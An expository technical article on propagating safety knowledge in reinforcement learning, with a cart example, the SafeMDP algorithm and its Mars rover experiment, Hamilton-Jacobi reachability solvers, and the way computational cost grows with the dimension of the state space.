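# Propagating safety through high-dimensional continuous state and action spaces in reinforcement learning

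## What safety propagation is

Safety propagation means inferring which untried states and actions are safe from the few that an agent already knows to be safe. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program that controls a robot, vehicle or other system) improves by trying actions and observing the results. An agent that can injure someone or wreck its own hardware cannot learn about danger by trying everything. In a continuous space, it also almost never returns to exactly the same state, so a record of past visits is of little use without a rule for extending it to new states.

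The state s is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, and the length of that list is the dimension of the state space. The state of a cart on a straight track has two dimensions, position p and velocity v. The state of a humanoid robot with 29 joints has at least 58, an angle and a velocity for each joint. The action a is the input the agent chooses, and the dynamics f give the next state, s′ = f(s, a). A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

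The cart problem is small enough to solve by hand. The cart's action is an acceleration between −1 and 1, and it must keep |p| at most 1. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) built the method in *FAITH* for a humanoid, but they test it first on this cart because they can compare the learned answer with the exact one.

A state s meets its constraint when its safety margin, the number g(s), is at least 0. For the cart, g(s) = 1 − |p|, the distance to the nearer end of the allowed stretch. Papers differ on the sign. Zhang and colleagues use a harm |p| − 1, which is −g. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) uses a cost that is zero where the constraint holds and positive where it fails.

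### Inside the limits and already lost

The margin describes a single instant. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car satisfies its constraint because it has not hit anything, but no driver can prevent the crash. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, calls such cases inevitable collision states and calculates that a vehicle with speed v and maximum braking ū needs a distance of v²/(2ū) to stop. The cart at p = 0.5 with v = 1.1 has 0.5 of track left but needs 0.605 to stop.

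Air traffic has the same structure, but with two vehicles. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) start with the pairs of aircraft positions that already break the five-mile separation rule, then add every state from which the aircraft can end up in such a pair despite the best control. They call the enlarged region the effective unsafe set.

The agent needs a control-invariant set, which is a set of states that some policy can always keep the system in. The set of states with |p| ≤ 1 and any velocity is not control-invariant. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) notes, for the same kind of system, that a cart at the limit with any outward speed will cross it because its braking force is finite. The maximal safe set is the largest control-invariant set that lies inside the constraint. It contains exactly the states from which failure can be avoided forever.

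### Similarity: from a state to its neighbours

Knowledge of safety can spread both through similarity and through dynamics. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) distinguish the two more clearly than most in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. In their problem, a rover explores terrain without knowing the margin g in advance, and can only take noisy measurements of it at places it visits.

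The similarity route needs a limit on how fast g can change. A Lipschitz constant L is an upper bound on the change in a function per unit of distance. On the cart, L = 1 for the margin, since a shift of 0.1 along the track changes 1 − |p| by at most 0.1. If s is an untried state, s′ a known one, d the distance between them and ε the uncertainty of the measurement, then s meets the constraint when

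g(s′) − ε − L·d(s, s′) > 0.

Suppose the agent measures g = 0.5 ± 0.1 at p = 0.5. Every position less than 0.4 away then passes the safety test, so the agent can identify safe positions up to p = 0.9 without visiting them.

A kernel states the same assumption less strictly, as a function that gives the correlation between the values at two points. A common choice is k(p, p′) = exp(−(p − p′)²/(2ℓ²)), where ℓ is a length that the user picks. With ℓ = 0.2, the values at two positions 0.1 apart have a correlation of 0.88, and the values at two positions 1 unit apart have almost none.

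A Gaussian process uses a kernel and some measurements to predict a value, with an uncertainty, at every point. With a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1 and one exact measurement, g = 0.5 at p = 0.5, the prediction at another point is 0.5k and its variance is 1 − k², where k is the kernel value between the two points. At p = 0.52, the prediction is 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the margin is positive even two standard deviations below the prediction. At p = 0.6, the prediction is 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.47, so the agent cannot yet call that position safe. One measurement lets the agent call about 0.05 of track safe in each direction. The Lipschitz test covered far more track, but only because somebody supplied the right L.

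Neither tool shows whether the agent can keep meeting the constraint, which depends on the dynamics. Applying similarity to g shows only that a state meets the constraint now. The cart's margin, for example, does not depend on velocity, so a state at p = 0.5 passes at any speed, including 1.1.

### Dynamics: from a state to the states that lead to it

In this approach, a state that meets its constraint is safe if some action leads from it to a safe state. Turchetta and colleagues require that the rover be able to reach a new state from the known safe set and return through safe states. SafeMDP, their algorithm for finite sets of states, visits only states that pass these checks and the similarity test.

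A single number can carry the same reasoning. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin that the agent will meet from s onward if it acts as safely as possible. It satisfies a recursion, which Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *CrossSafe*, state in this form:

V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

Here g(s) is the current margin, and V(f(s, a)) is the smallest future margin if the agent takes action a and then acts optimally. The maximum selects the best action, and the outer minimum takes the smaller of the current margin and the best achievable future margin. Larger margins later therefore cannot offset a small one, whereas high rewards can offset low ones in an ordinary sum of rewards. The maximal safe set consists of all states where V(s) is at least 0.

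We can compute V by starting with the guess V = g and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, with each round accounting for one more future step. For the cart at (0.5, 1.1) with steps of 0.1 time units, the starting guess is 0.5, which looks safe. After six rounds the value has fallen to 0.02. The seventh round brings it to −0.025, because seven steps of full braking end at p = 1.025. After eleven rounds it settles at −0.105. The repeated updates have propagated the failure at the end of the track back to a state in the middle of the right-hand half.

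The starting guess matters because, on a track of finite length, any constant below the lowest margin also satisfies the recursion and would label every state unsafe. Starting from g avoids this, since the values only fall until they reach the largest solution. A learning algorithm with a randomly initialised network has no such protection. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this is because the undiscounted update is not a contraction, meaning that it does not move every starting guess towards the same answer. *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) addressed this by adding a discount factor when it adapted the safety value from reachability analysis, the part of control theory that computes which states a system can or cannot avoid.

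If wind or another vehicle adds a disturbance d, the recursion finds the worst d for each action, then picks the action with the best worst-case value. Derajić lets the disturbance react to the control but not anticipate it. This assumption is cautious because a state that is safe against such a disturbance is also safe against any disturbance that depends on less information.

### The cart's safety value

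For the cart there is a formula. Suppose first that it moves to the right, v > 0. Full braking stops it after v²/2, and no other action stops it sooner, so under every policy the cart passes through both p and p + v²/2. The largest |p| on its path is therefore at least the larger of |p| and |p + v²/2|. Full braking, followed by standing still, achieves exactly that, because the path then covers only the stretch between those two points and |p| is largest at one of the ends. Motion to the left is the mirror image and gives p − v²/2. Writing v|v| in place of v² covers both directions:

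V(p, v) = 1 − max( |p|, |p + v|v|/2| ).

At (0.5, 0.9) the stopping point is 0.5 + 0.405 = 0.905, so V = 0.095 and the state is safe. At (0.5, 1.1) the stopping point is 1.105, so V = −0.105 and the state is lost. Both states have g = 0.5. At p = 0.5, the border between safe and lost states is at a velocity of 1. Direction also matters, because at (0.5, −1.1) the cart is moving toward the middle of the track and V = 0.5.

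The formula also separates safe actions from unsafe ones. If the agent starts at (0.5, 0.9) and holds one acceleration for 0.1 time units, full braking leaves V at 0.095. Coasting lowers V to 0.005, which is still safe, and accelerating lowers it to −0.095, which is unsafe. The agent can therefore coast for one step, but then has to brake almost at once.

In the square where |p| and |v| are both at most 1, the formula implies that one in twelve apparently safe states, or about 8.3%, is lost, meaning that failure is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues drew starting states evenly from that square for 4,096 test episodes and found that 350 of them, or 8.5%, were lost. A modest disturbance increases the share. If an outside push of up to 0.2 works against the brakes, the cart at (0.5, 0.9) needs a distance of 0.506 to stop but has only 0.5, so a state that was safe without the push becomes lost.

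Similarity arguments apply to V as well as to g. At speeds up to 1.1, V changes by at most 1.49 per unit of distance in the plane of position and velocity. V is 0.095 at (0.5, 0.9), so every state within about 0.06 of that point is also safe. Unlike the conclusion from g, this one covers the future as well as the present. But it requires already knowing V and its Lipschitz constant.

Few systems have a formula like the cart's. The direct replacement is a table. At 101 values per axis, the cart's table needs 10,201 entries, and each further dimension multiplies that number by 101. A surrogate is a function with a fixed number of parameters, usually a neural network, that replaces the table or a kernel model. A network with two inputs, one layer of 32 units and one output has 129 parameters. A safety critic is a surrogate that an agent trains from experience to estimate the safety value of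 a state and action together. It can rank actions without a model of the dynamics.

This saving reduces certainty. Derajić points out that a small error near the border can flip the sign of the predicted value, and that a low error at the sampled states does not guarantee a low error between them. In the cart example, an overestimate of 0.11 at (0.5, 1.1) is enough to make the prediction positive. The state is then false-safe, meaning that the method labels it safe even though the agent cannot avoid failure from it.

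### A limit on every state or on the expected total

Much of the literature on safe reinforcement learning uses "constraint" in a weaker sense, that of the constrained Markov decision process, where each step has a cost and the policy must keep the expected sum of costs below a threshold. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the popularity of this formulation to convenience, because expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward and familiar algorithms therefore carry over.

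*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use on the way to a charging station must stay below the charge in its battery. A constraint on the total suits this case because no single moment of the journey is dangerous by itself. Constraining only the expected total is doubtful, though, since a car that uses less than its charge on average can still run out on some trips. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes a stricter formulation that keeps the total under the limit in every run.

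Limiting the expected total cost is a poor way to prevent collisions. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the threshold is 0.1, a policy that crashes in one run out of ten complies. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead describes a hard limit that every transition must respect. Imposing these limits separately becomes computationally demanding as episodes grow longer, so *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) limits the largest cost along the trajectory. The safety value works the same way, but uses the smallest margin instead of the largest cost. The expected-total and state-wise constraints are equivalent only when the threshold is zero, because a cost that is never negative and averages zero is zero in practically every run.

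### What to settle before choosing a method

The better the user knows the dynamics f, the more the agent can use computation in place of experience. If the agent has f, it can evaluate V(f(s, a)) for an action it has never tried; otherwise it has to learn from recorded transitions. Usually the user knows f only approximately, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system differs from it significantly. If the user can bound the difference, they can include it in the recursion as a disturbance.

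A method that prevents failures after training may still allow them during training. Zhang and colleagues train in simulation and keep unsafe transitions in memory because the critic uses them to learn where the border of the safe region is. A rover on another planet can't learn from failures this way. Turchetta and colleagues forbid unsafe visits from the start, which requires an initial set of safe states, known dynamics and an assumption about how smoothly the safety margin varies.

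Guarantees vary in strength. Reachability analysis gives a worst-case guarantee for the model, while Turchetta and colleagues prove that theirs holds with high probability. Zhang and colleagues report that their humanoid stayed clear of the protected areas in 99.95% of 4,096 simulated walks, but they say the learned controller has no formal guarantee.

These choices limit one another. A user who does not know the margin and cannot accept a single failure needs an outside assumption, because if the margin could jump without warning between neighbouring states, no number of safe visits would justify trying a new state.

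## The exact procedure on a finite set of states

In SafeMDP, the algorithm by Turchetta and colleagues for finite sets of states, the agent starts in a safe seed S₀, a small set of states that the user already knows to be safe. It enlarges this set one noisy measurement at a time. Its task is to identify as many safe states as possible without ever entering an unsafe one, and there is no reward to collect.

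The agent keeps two sets of states. The set S contains the states that meet the constraint with high probability. The set Ŝ contains the members of S that the agent can also reach and return from. The agent chooses only states in Ŝ to measure.

### The steps of one iteration

At the start of each iteration, the agent computes a confidence interval μ(s) ± √β·σ(s) for each state s, where μ(s) and σ(s) are the Gaussian process's prediction and standard deviation, and β sets the width. It then intersects this interval with all earlier intervals for the same state to get a new interval from l(s) to u(s). Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, call this an intersectional confidence interval, in contrast to the naive one that uses only the latest prediction. The intersection can only shrink, so a state that has passed the safety test never fails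 it later.

Next comes the Lipschitz test, now with the lower bound l(s′) in place of a single measurement minus its error. A state s enters S if the previous Ŝ contains some state s′ with

l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ 0.

The agent then applies two tests that use the dynamics. The reach test requires that s be in the previous Ŝ or reachable from it in one action. The return test requires a path of any length from s back to the previous Ŝ that passes only through S. To find the states with such a path, the agent starts with the previous Ŝ, adds every state in S from which some action leads into it, and repeats with the enlarged set until there are no more states to add. The recursion for the safety value works in the opposite direction, starting with every state that meets the constraint and removing the lost ones. If the return computation stops early, it misses some states that pass the return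 test but doesn't include any that fail it.

The agent now has to decide where to measure. Many safe states lie far from the border, and measuring them would not help classify new states. An expander is a state s in Ŝ where a measurement as high as u(s) would bring at least one new state into S, meaning that u(s) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ 0 for some s′ outside S. Turchetta and colleagues adapted this idea from SafeOpt, an earlier algorithm for problems where the agent can jump to any point.

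The agent chooses the expander with the widest interval and walks there by the shortest safe path, which it finds with Dijkstra's algorithm (a standard search method for graphs). It then takes a measurement and updates the Gaussian process. The run ends when no expanders remain or when the widest interval among them is no wider than a chosen accuracy ε. Choosing the widest interval gets the most information from each measurement, but the agent may have to walk a long way between measurements.

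### One iteration by hand

This invented example has six states in a row, one unit apart, with L = 0.3. The agent can stay where it is or move one state left or right, except that it cannot climb from state 5 back to state 4, because the ground drops between them. The previous Ŝ is {1, 2}, and the agent stands in state 1.

| State | Interval for g | Best lower bound from states 1 and 2 | In S | Passes reach test | Passes return test | In Ŝ |
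|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.7 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | −0.2 to 1.4 | 0.4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | −0.8 to 1.6 | 0.1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 5 | −1.2 to 1.6 | −0.2 | no | no | no | no |
| 6 | −1.4 to 1.6 | −0.5 | no | no | no | no |

State 2's lower bound of 0.7 guarantees at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 at state 3 and 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 at state 4, but it gives no useful bound at state 5. State 4 meets the constraint and has a way back through state 3, but it is two steps from the previous Ŝ, so the procedure cannot add it until the next iteration.

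States 5 and 6 are still outside S. A measurement at state 1 cannot add either of them, because even the upper bound at state 1 gives 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 at state 5. State 2 is an expander, since 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1, and so is state 3, since 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8. The interval is 1.6 wide at state 3 and 0.3 wide at state 2, so the agent walks from state 1 through state 2 to state 3 and takes its measurement at state 3.

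Suppose the measurement is 0.8 and the interval at state 3 shrinks to [0.7, 0.9]. In the next iteration the Lipschitz test gives 0.4 at state 4 and 0.1 at state 5, so both are in S. State 4 is now one step from the known set and joins Ŝ. State 5 comes within one step an iteration later, but it fails the return test because of the drop. No further measurement can change that, so state 5 stays out of Ŝ, and so does state 6 behind it.

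Excluding state 5 is stricter than the safety value requires. The agent could stay in state 5 forever without breaking the constraint, so V is at least 0 there and the state belongs to the maximal safe set. A conference reviewer of the paper by Turchetta and colleagues asked why an agent that is always in a safe state needs a way back. Exploration needs one because an agent that drops into state 5 can never again measure anything on the upper level. The return test ensures that the agent can get from any state in Ŝ to any other, so it can always reach its next target.

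### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem compares the agent with an ideal explorer that starts from S₀ and repeats the three tests until it can add nothing more. Let Rε be the set that this explorer finds if it knows the margin at its safe states to within ε, and R₀ the set it finds if it knows the margin exactly. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

g(s) ≥ 0 at every state the agent visits, and Rε ⊆ Ŝ ⊆ R₀ after at most t* measurements.

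In words, the agent never visits a state that breaks the constraint, and it ends up with everything that an explorer with error ε could have found. The number t* is the smallest integer that satisfies

t* / (β·γ) ≥ C·N / ε².

Here N is the number of states in R₀, and C = 8/log(1 + 1/η²) depends only on the noise level η. The quantity γ is the most information that t* measurements can give about the margin, and is larger when the kernel allows the margin to change quickly. The bound therefore rises with the number of states in the safe region, which multiplies with each dimension added to a grid.

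The safety half of the proof uses the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the confidence intervals are correct at every state and in every iteration. When they are, any state s that passes the Lipschitz test is safe, because some s′ satisfies 0 ≤ l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≤ g(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≤ g(s). The first inequality is the test, the second holds because l(s′) is a true lower bound, and the third follows from the definition of the Lipschitz constant.

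The exploration half follows from counting measurements. While Ŝ stays the same, the agent always measures the expander with the widest interval, so after a limited number of measurements all those intervals are narrower than ε. Then either the tests add a new state to Ŝ or the agent has already found all of Rε. Since Ŝ can grow at most N times, the total number of measurements is at most N times the number needed for one growth step.

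Correct intervals at every state and in every iteration require a very large β. The theorem sets it to

β = 2B + 300·γ·log³(t/δ),

where B bounds how irregular the margin can be under the chosen kernel. With δ = 0.05, t = 100, B = 0 and γ as low as 1, β is about 132,000. The interval then extends 363 standard deviations to each side of the prediction, and an agent with bounds that wide would need an enormous number of measurements before it could call anything new safe.

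### What the user has to supply

The proof depends on four conditions:

- The set of states is finite, and the margin at each state does not change over time.
- The dynamics are deterministic, and the agent knows them.
- Every state in the seed meets the constraint, and the agent can travel between any two of them without leaving the seed. A single state is enough if some action keeps the agent there.
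- The user knows the Lipschitz constant L, a suitable kernel, the bound B and a bound on the measurement noise.

The reviewers of Turchetta and colleagues mostly doubted the last condition. One wrote that users rarely know L in real problems and that choosing the highest plausible value would slow exploration. In the row of six states, raising L from 0.3 to 0.8 lowers the margin guaranteed at state 3 to 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1, so the agent finds nothing new. A value of L that is too low is worse, because the Lipschitz test can then admit states that break the constraint. The same reviewer pointed out that some problems have no finite L. For example, the margin can jump from safe to unsafe when a robot hits an obstacle.

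The return test is not enough when the margin changes over time. Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety*, consider a rover near the poles of the moon, where the light it needs for power and vision shifts. A path back to the earlier safe set is of little use if that area is now dark. The agent needs a path to states that will be safe when it arrives. This makes the definition circular, because the safe set at one step depends on the safe set at the next. Wachi and colleagues avoid the circularity by estimating the future safe set cautiously, using a second Lipschitz constant that limits how fast the margin can change over time.

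### The Mars terrain experiment

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in simulation, on elevation data from a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. Each square metre is one state, for 8,400 in total, and the rover can move up, down, left or right. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30°, but to leave a safety margin, they counted any climb steeper than 25° as unsafe. A 25° slope rises about 0.47 metres from one square to the next.

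The danger here depends on the move rather than the place, because the rover can roll down a slope that it could not climb. SafeMDP therefore adds an artificial state for every action. The rover passes through this state on its way to the next square, and the state is given the margin of the move. The dynamics treat Mars as flat, so every move succeeds, and only the margin accounts for slopes.

The map has a hill in one corner that the rover cannot climb and a crater in another that it can enter but not leave. In 525 iterations SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. Turchetta and colleagues also ran four simpler methods, each for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe action:

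| Method | What happened |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP without expanders | Stayed safe, but explored only a small part of the area |
| SafeMDP without the return test | Soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target |
| Exploration without the safety constraint | Crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

The second and third rows show why the agent needs both kinds of propagation. The rover without the return test would not attempt a steep climb, but it could still go down into a place where every way out was too steep. The rover without the safety constraint checked that it could return, but it used a model in which every move succeeds.

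In the successful run, Turchetta and colleagues did not follow the theorem. They fixed β at 2 for all iterations, so the intervals extended only 1.41 standard deviations to each side. A normally distributed value falls below such a lower bound about 8% of the time. They also took the safe set directly from the Gaussian process and used the Lipschitz constant only to find expanders. Under that rule, state 3 in the worked example would have stayed out of S, because its own lower bound is −0.2. They chose a small β because a guarantee over the whole run makes the agent very cautious, since every step beyond the known set uses up part of the permitted failure probability. With a fixed β, they aimed for safety in each iteration separately.

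The kernel settings weaken the evidence further. Turchetta and colleagues used a length scale of 14.5 metres and a prior standard deviation of 10 metres for the heights, and they write that the coarse grid made tuning necessary for both safety and good exploration. A rover on unfamiliar ground has no map to tune on. The experiment therefore supports the algorithm's design, especially the return test and the expanders, more than it supports the guarantee.

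### The linear program that SafeMDP avoids

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, had already built an explorer around the ability to return. Their agent does not know the dynamics and holds a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible transition rules. They call a policy δ-safe if, whenever an order to return arrives, the agent can get home with probability at least δ. (Their δ is the required chance of success, while in SafeMDP's theorem δ is the permitted chance of failure.)

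Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore replace the belief with its average transition rule and subtract a penalty for every uncertain move. This gives a lower bound on the probability of getting home. Any policy whose bound satisfies the constraint is safe, but the agent also rejects some safe policies because their bound is too low. In their terrain experiments, the penalty was about twice as large as necessary.

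Even this simplified problem takes two optimisations. The agent first computes the best way home from every state, and then the best exploration policy that keeps the chance of getting home high enough. Moldovan and Abbeel solve both as linear programs and must repeat the computation after every step, because each observation changes the agent's belief. On a map of Mars with 5,000 squares, each 20 metres wide, planning took an average of 5.86 seconds per step at δ = 0.98, or about 24 hours over the experiment's 15,000 steps. The safety constraint also helped exploration, since the explorer without it soon got stuck in a crater and learned less than half as much about the terrain.

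SafeMDP avoids the linear programs by putting all the uncertainty into the margin. The dynamics then form a fixed graph, so the agent can look for a way back with an ordinary graph search, without probabilities. SafeMDP's *API Documentation* lists separate functions for finding the reachable set, the returnable set and the shortest path on this graph.

This should take much less computation, but it is unclear how much less. A reviewer of the submitted paper by Turchetta and colleagues objected that it claimed to need vastly less computation without analysing this in the experiments, and that it did not compare SafeMDP with Moldovan and Abbeel's method. The published version claims only that SafeMDP needs less computation, and compares it with just the four simpler methods. Comparing the two Mars experiments would not show the size of the saving either, because Moldovan and Abbeel's rover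 could climb only 5° and moved between much larger squares.

The separation also rules out problems in which the same action can have different results. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example where one action is the first step of two policies, one safe at the 0.8 level and the other certain to end in a trap. It makes no sense to label that action itself safe or unsafe, because the risk depends on what the agent does afterwards and how often. SafeMDP can label states and actions one by one only because an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state, which is not true of a rover whose wheels sometimes slip.

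## Why the cost grows with dimension

In SafeMDP's Mars experiment, the rover's state is its two-dimensional position on a map of 8,400 squares. If the state also had to include speed and heading, with 100 values for each, it would have four dimensions and 84 million possible values.

As the dimension grows, a method can need more memory for the table, more time for each sweep over it, more computation to find the best action, more computation for the kernel's algebra, and more measurements of the real system. A substitute method usually reduces only some of these, so a user should estimate each one before choosing.

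### The table and one sweep over it

A table with m values per axis has mⁿ entries in n dimensions. One sweep of the safety recursion updates every entry, which requires evaluating V(f(s, a)) for each candidate action. The estimates below assume 100 values per axis, 4 bytes per entry, ten candidate actions and a computer that evaluates a billion state-action pairs per second.

| Dimensions | Entries | Memory | One sweep |
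|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 40 kilobytes | 0.1 milliseconds |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 400 megabytes | 1 second |
| 6 | 10¹² | 4 terabytes | 2.8 hours |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 400 million terabytes | 32,000 years |

These sweep times are underestimates, because the next state almost never falls on a grid point and the program has to interpolate between the values at the corners of the surrounding cell. A cell in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, which is 4 in two dimensions, 64 in six and 1,024 in ten. One sweep is also rarely enough. The cart at (0.5, 1.1) needed eleven.

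SafeMDP's set expansion can take more computation than a sweep because it compares pairs of states. To find the expanders, the agent tests each state in Ŝ against each state outside S. If each group contains half of the 8,400 squares, this takes 17.6 million distance tests per iteration. With the same split on a four-dimensional grid of 10⁸ states, it takes 2.5 × 10¹⁵ tests, or 29 days at a billion tests per second. The agent can skip pairs that are too far apart for the Lipschitz test to succeed, but the number of nearby states also grows with dimension. If a good measurement reaches four grid steps in both directions along each axis, the agent still has to test up to 9ⁿ states around each candidate in n dimensions, which is 81 in two dimensions and 531,441 in six.

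### How far grid solvers have come

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the continuous-time form of the safety recursion. Let F(s, a) be the rate at which the state changes, and ∇V the slope of V along each coordinate. Over a short time Δt, the best next value is about V + Δt · max over a of ∇V·F(s, a). In its simplest form, a solver starts with V = g and repeats

V(s) ← min{ V(s), V(s) + Δt · max over a of ∇V(s)·F(s, a) }.

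The minimum prevents the value from rising, as in the discrete recursion. The solver still stores V on a grid, so it has the same memory problem.

For years the practical limit was about five dimensions, according to both *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (Rubies-Royo, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2018) and *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* (Shih, Meier and Rai). In the first paper, a grid solver took 20 seconds for a moving point in two dimensions, with 121 values per axis, and 3 days for a four-dimensional vehicle at the same resolution. The two systems differ, but both runs took a little over a thousandth of a second per grid entry. At that rate and resolution, a six-dimensional grid would take about 120 years.

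Graphics processors have since greatly reduced the time per entry. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) timed their solver for two, three and four dimensions against the widely used library hj_reachability on the same workstation graphics card. The three-dimensional test, Air3D, is a pursuit between two vehicles, described by their relative position and heading. The four-dimensional test is another pursuit between two vehicles.

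| Problem | Values per axis | Entries | New solver | hj_reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D | 51 | 133,000 | 9 ms | 52 ms |
| Air3D | 101 | 1.0 million | 102 ms | 804 ms |
| 4D pursuit | 31 | 0.9 million | 16 ms | 150 ms |
| 4D pursuit | 51 | 6.8 million | 222 ms | 3,885 ms |

A robot can therefore recompute a small safe set while it moves, which helps when the wind or the obstacles change during a mission. Earlier users computed the set once, over minutes or hours, and then looked up values from it.

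It does not change the growth with dimension, as Weekly and Bayen point out. Halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of entries by 2ⁿ. The solver must also halve its time step, because the calculation becomes unstable if changes in V travel more than about one cell per step. In four dimensions, halving the spacing therefore takes 32 times the work. By the same rule, going from 31 to 51 values per axis should take 12 times as long, and the measured ratio is 13.5.

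Adding a fifth axis of 51 values would raise the time from 0.22 to about 11 seconds. A sixth would raise it to about ten minutes, but one copy of the six-axis table would take 70 gigabytes, and the card has 20 gigabytes of memory. The new solver needs roughly 37,000 times less time per entry than the one timed in 2018, though the problems and hardware differ. At 121 values per axis, a speed-up that large offsets the added time of little more than two extra dimensions.

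Coarse grids also need checking. In the four-dimensional pursuit, the unsafe region from the new solver was 7.1 to 7.5% smaller than the one from hj_reachability. Weekly and Bayen traced the gap to two numerical choices, mainly how each program estimates values beyond the edge of the grid, which the unsafe region touched. With the same choices in both programs, the sizes agreed to within 0.6%. A user could also move the edge further out, but making the grid 1.5 times as long in each of the four dimensions would multiply the number of entries by about five.

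### Searching over actions

The sweep times above assumed ten candidate actions, which suits a cart with one motor. Ten values for each of p action components give 10ᵖ combinations. A humanoid with 29 independently driven joints has 10²⁹ combinations, and the solver would have to search them for every state.

The solver can avoid this search for many mechanical systems because each action component enters the dynamics linearly, possibly multiplied by a function of the state. Such systems are called control-affine, and Rubies-Royo and colleagues use this property. ∇V·F(s, a) is then also linear in the action, so if each component has its own lower and upper limit, one of those limits is always a best choice, and the solver can choose each component independently. For the humanoid, the search shrinks to 29 choices between two values.

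The shortcut of choosing each action component separately requires the gradient of V, and the limits on each component must not depend on the others. If all the motors draw on one limited battery, for example, running one at high power leaves less for the others. In discrete time, V(f(s, a)) is generally nonlinear in the action even when the dynamics are linear in it, so the shortcut is reliable only for short time steps.

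### Kernel algebra

A Gaussian process needs no table of states, but it does need a table of measurements. After t measurements, the prediction in the formula that Turchetta and colleagues use is

μ(s) = k(s)ᵀ (K + η²I)⁻¹ y.

The vector y holds the measured values, k(s) holds the kernel values between s and each measured state, and η is the noise level. K is the t × t matrix of kernel values between all pairs of measured states. The usual way to solve this system exactly, a Cholesky factorisation, takes about t³/3 arithmetic operations. For 1,000 measurements, K takes 8 megabytes at 8 bytes per number, and the factorisation takes about 330 million operations. For 100,000 measurements, K takes 80 gigabytes, and the factorisation takes a million times as many operations.

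An explorer must also compute the uncertainty at every state it might visit, which takes about t² operations per state. With 525 measurements and 8,400 states, that is 2.3 billion operations per iteration. A program that adds measurements one by one can update the previous factorisation instead of recomputing it. Each step then takes fewer operations, but the total over the run still grows with the cube of the number of measurements.

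Kernel algebra takes more computation in higher dimensions mainly because the model needs more measurements. Computing one kernel value for a 58-dimensional state takes only a little longer than for a two-dimensional one.

### Measurements, whatever the model

Suppose the user knows only that the margin is Lipschitz with constant L = 1, where every coordinate is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and distance is the largest coordinate difference. Suppose also that every measurement of the margin is noiseless and equals 0.1. Each measurement then proves that the constraint is met throughout the region within 0.1 of the measured state, which is a cube with sides of 0.2. Covering the whole n-dimensional space takes at least 5ⁿ such cubes, which is 25 in two dimensions, 15,625 in six, about 10 million in ten and about 3 × 10⁴⁰ in the humanoid's 58.

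No choice of model gets around this count. Suppose the agent leaves a gap, so that the nearest measurement to some state s₀ is at a distance r greater than 0.1. A margin of 0.1 everywhere fits the data, but so does the function

g(s) = min{ 0.1, 0.1 − r + d(s, s₀) }.

This function is also Lipschitz with L = 1. It equals 0.1 at every measured state and falls to a negative value, 0.1 − r, at s₀. A table, a Gaussian process and a neural network would each receive the same data in both cases. Each would produce some prediction at s₀, but the data alone could not show whether s₀ was safe.

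A measurement covers more of the space when the measured margin is larger. In this example, a margin of 0.5 at the centre would cover the whole space. The agent can therefore take few measurements deep inside the safe region and many near its border. But the border of an n-dimensional region has n − 1 dimensions, so concentrating on it removes only one dimension from the problem. With 100 cells per axis in six dimensions, a flat border still passes through 10¹⁰ cells.

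A smoother margin needs fewer measurements, because the slope and curvature at one point help predict the values further away. In the Matérn kernels, a standard family, a larger parameter ν means a smoother function. Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, quote a lower limit for the related task of finding the maximum of an unknown function from noisy measurements. For a Matérn kernel in d dimensions, no algorithm can guarantee a total shortfall, or regret, that grows more slowly than about T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)) over T measurements. *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025) gives the same limit.

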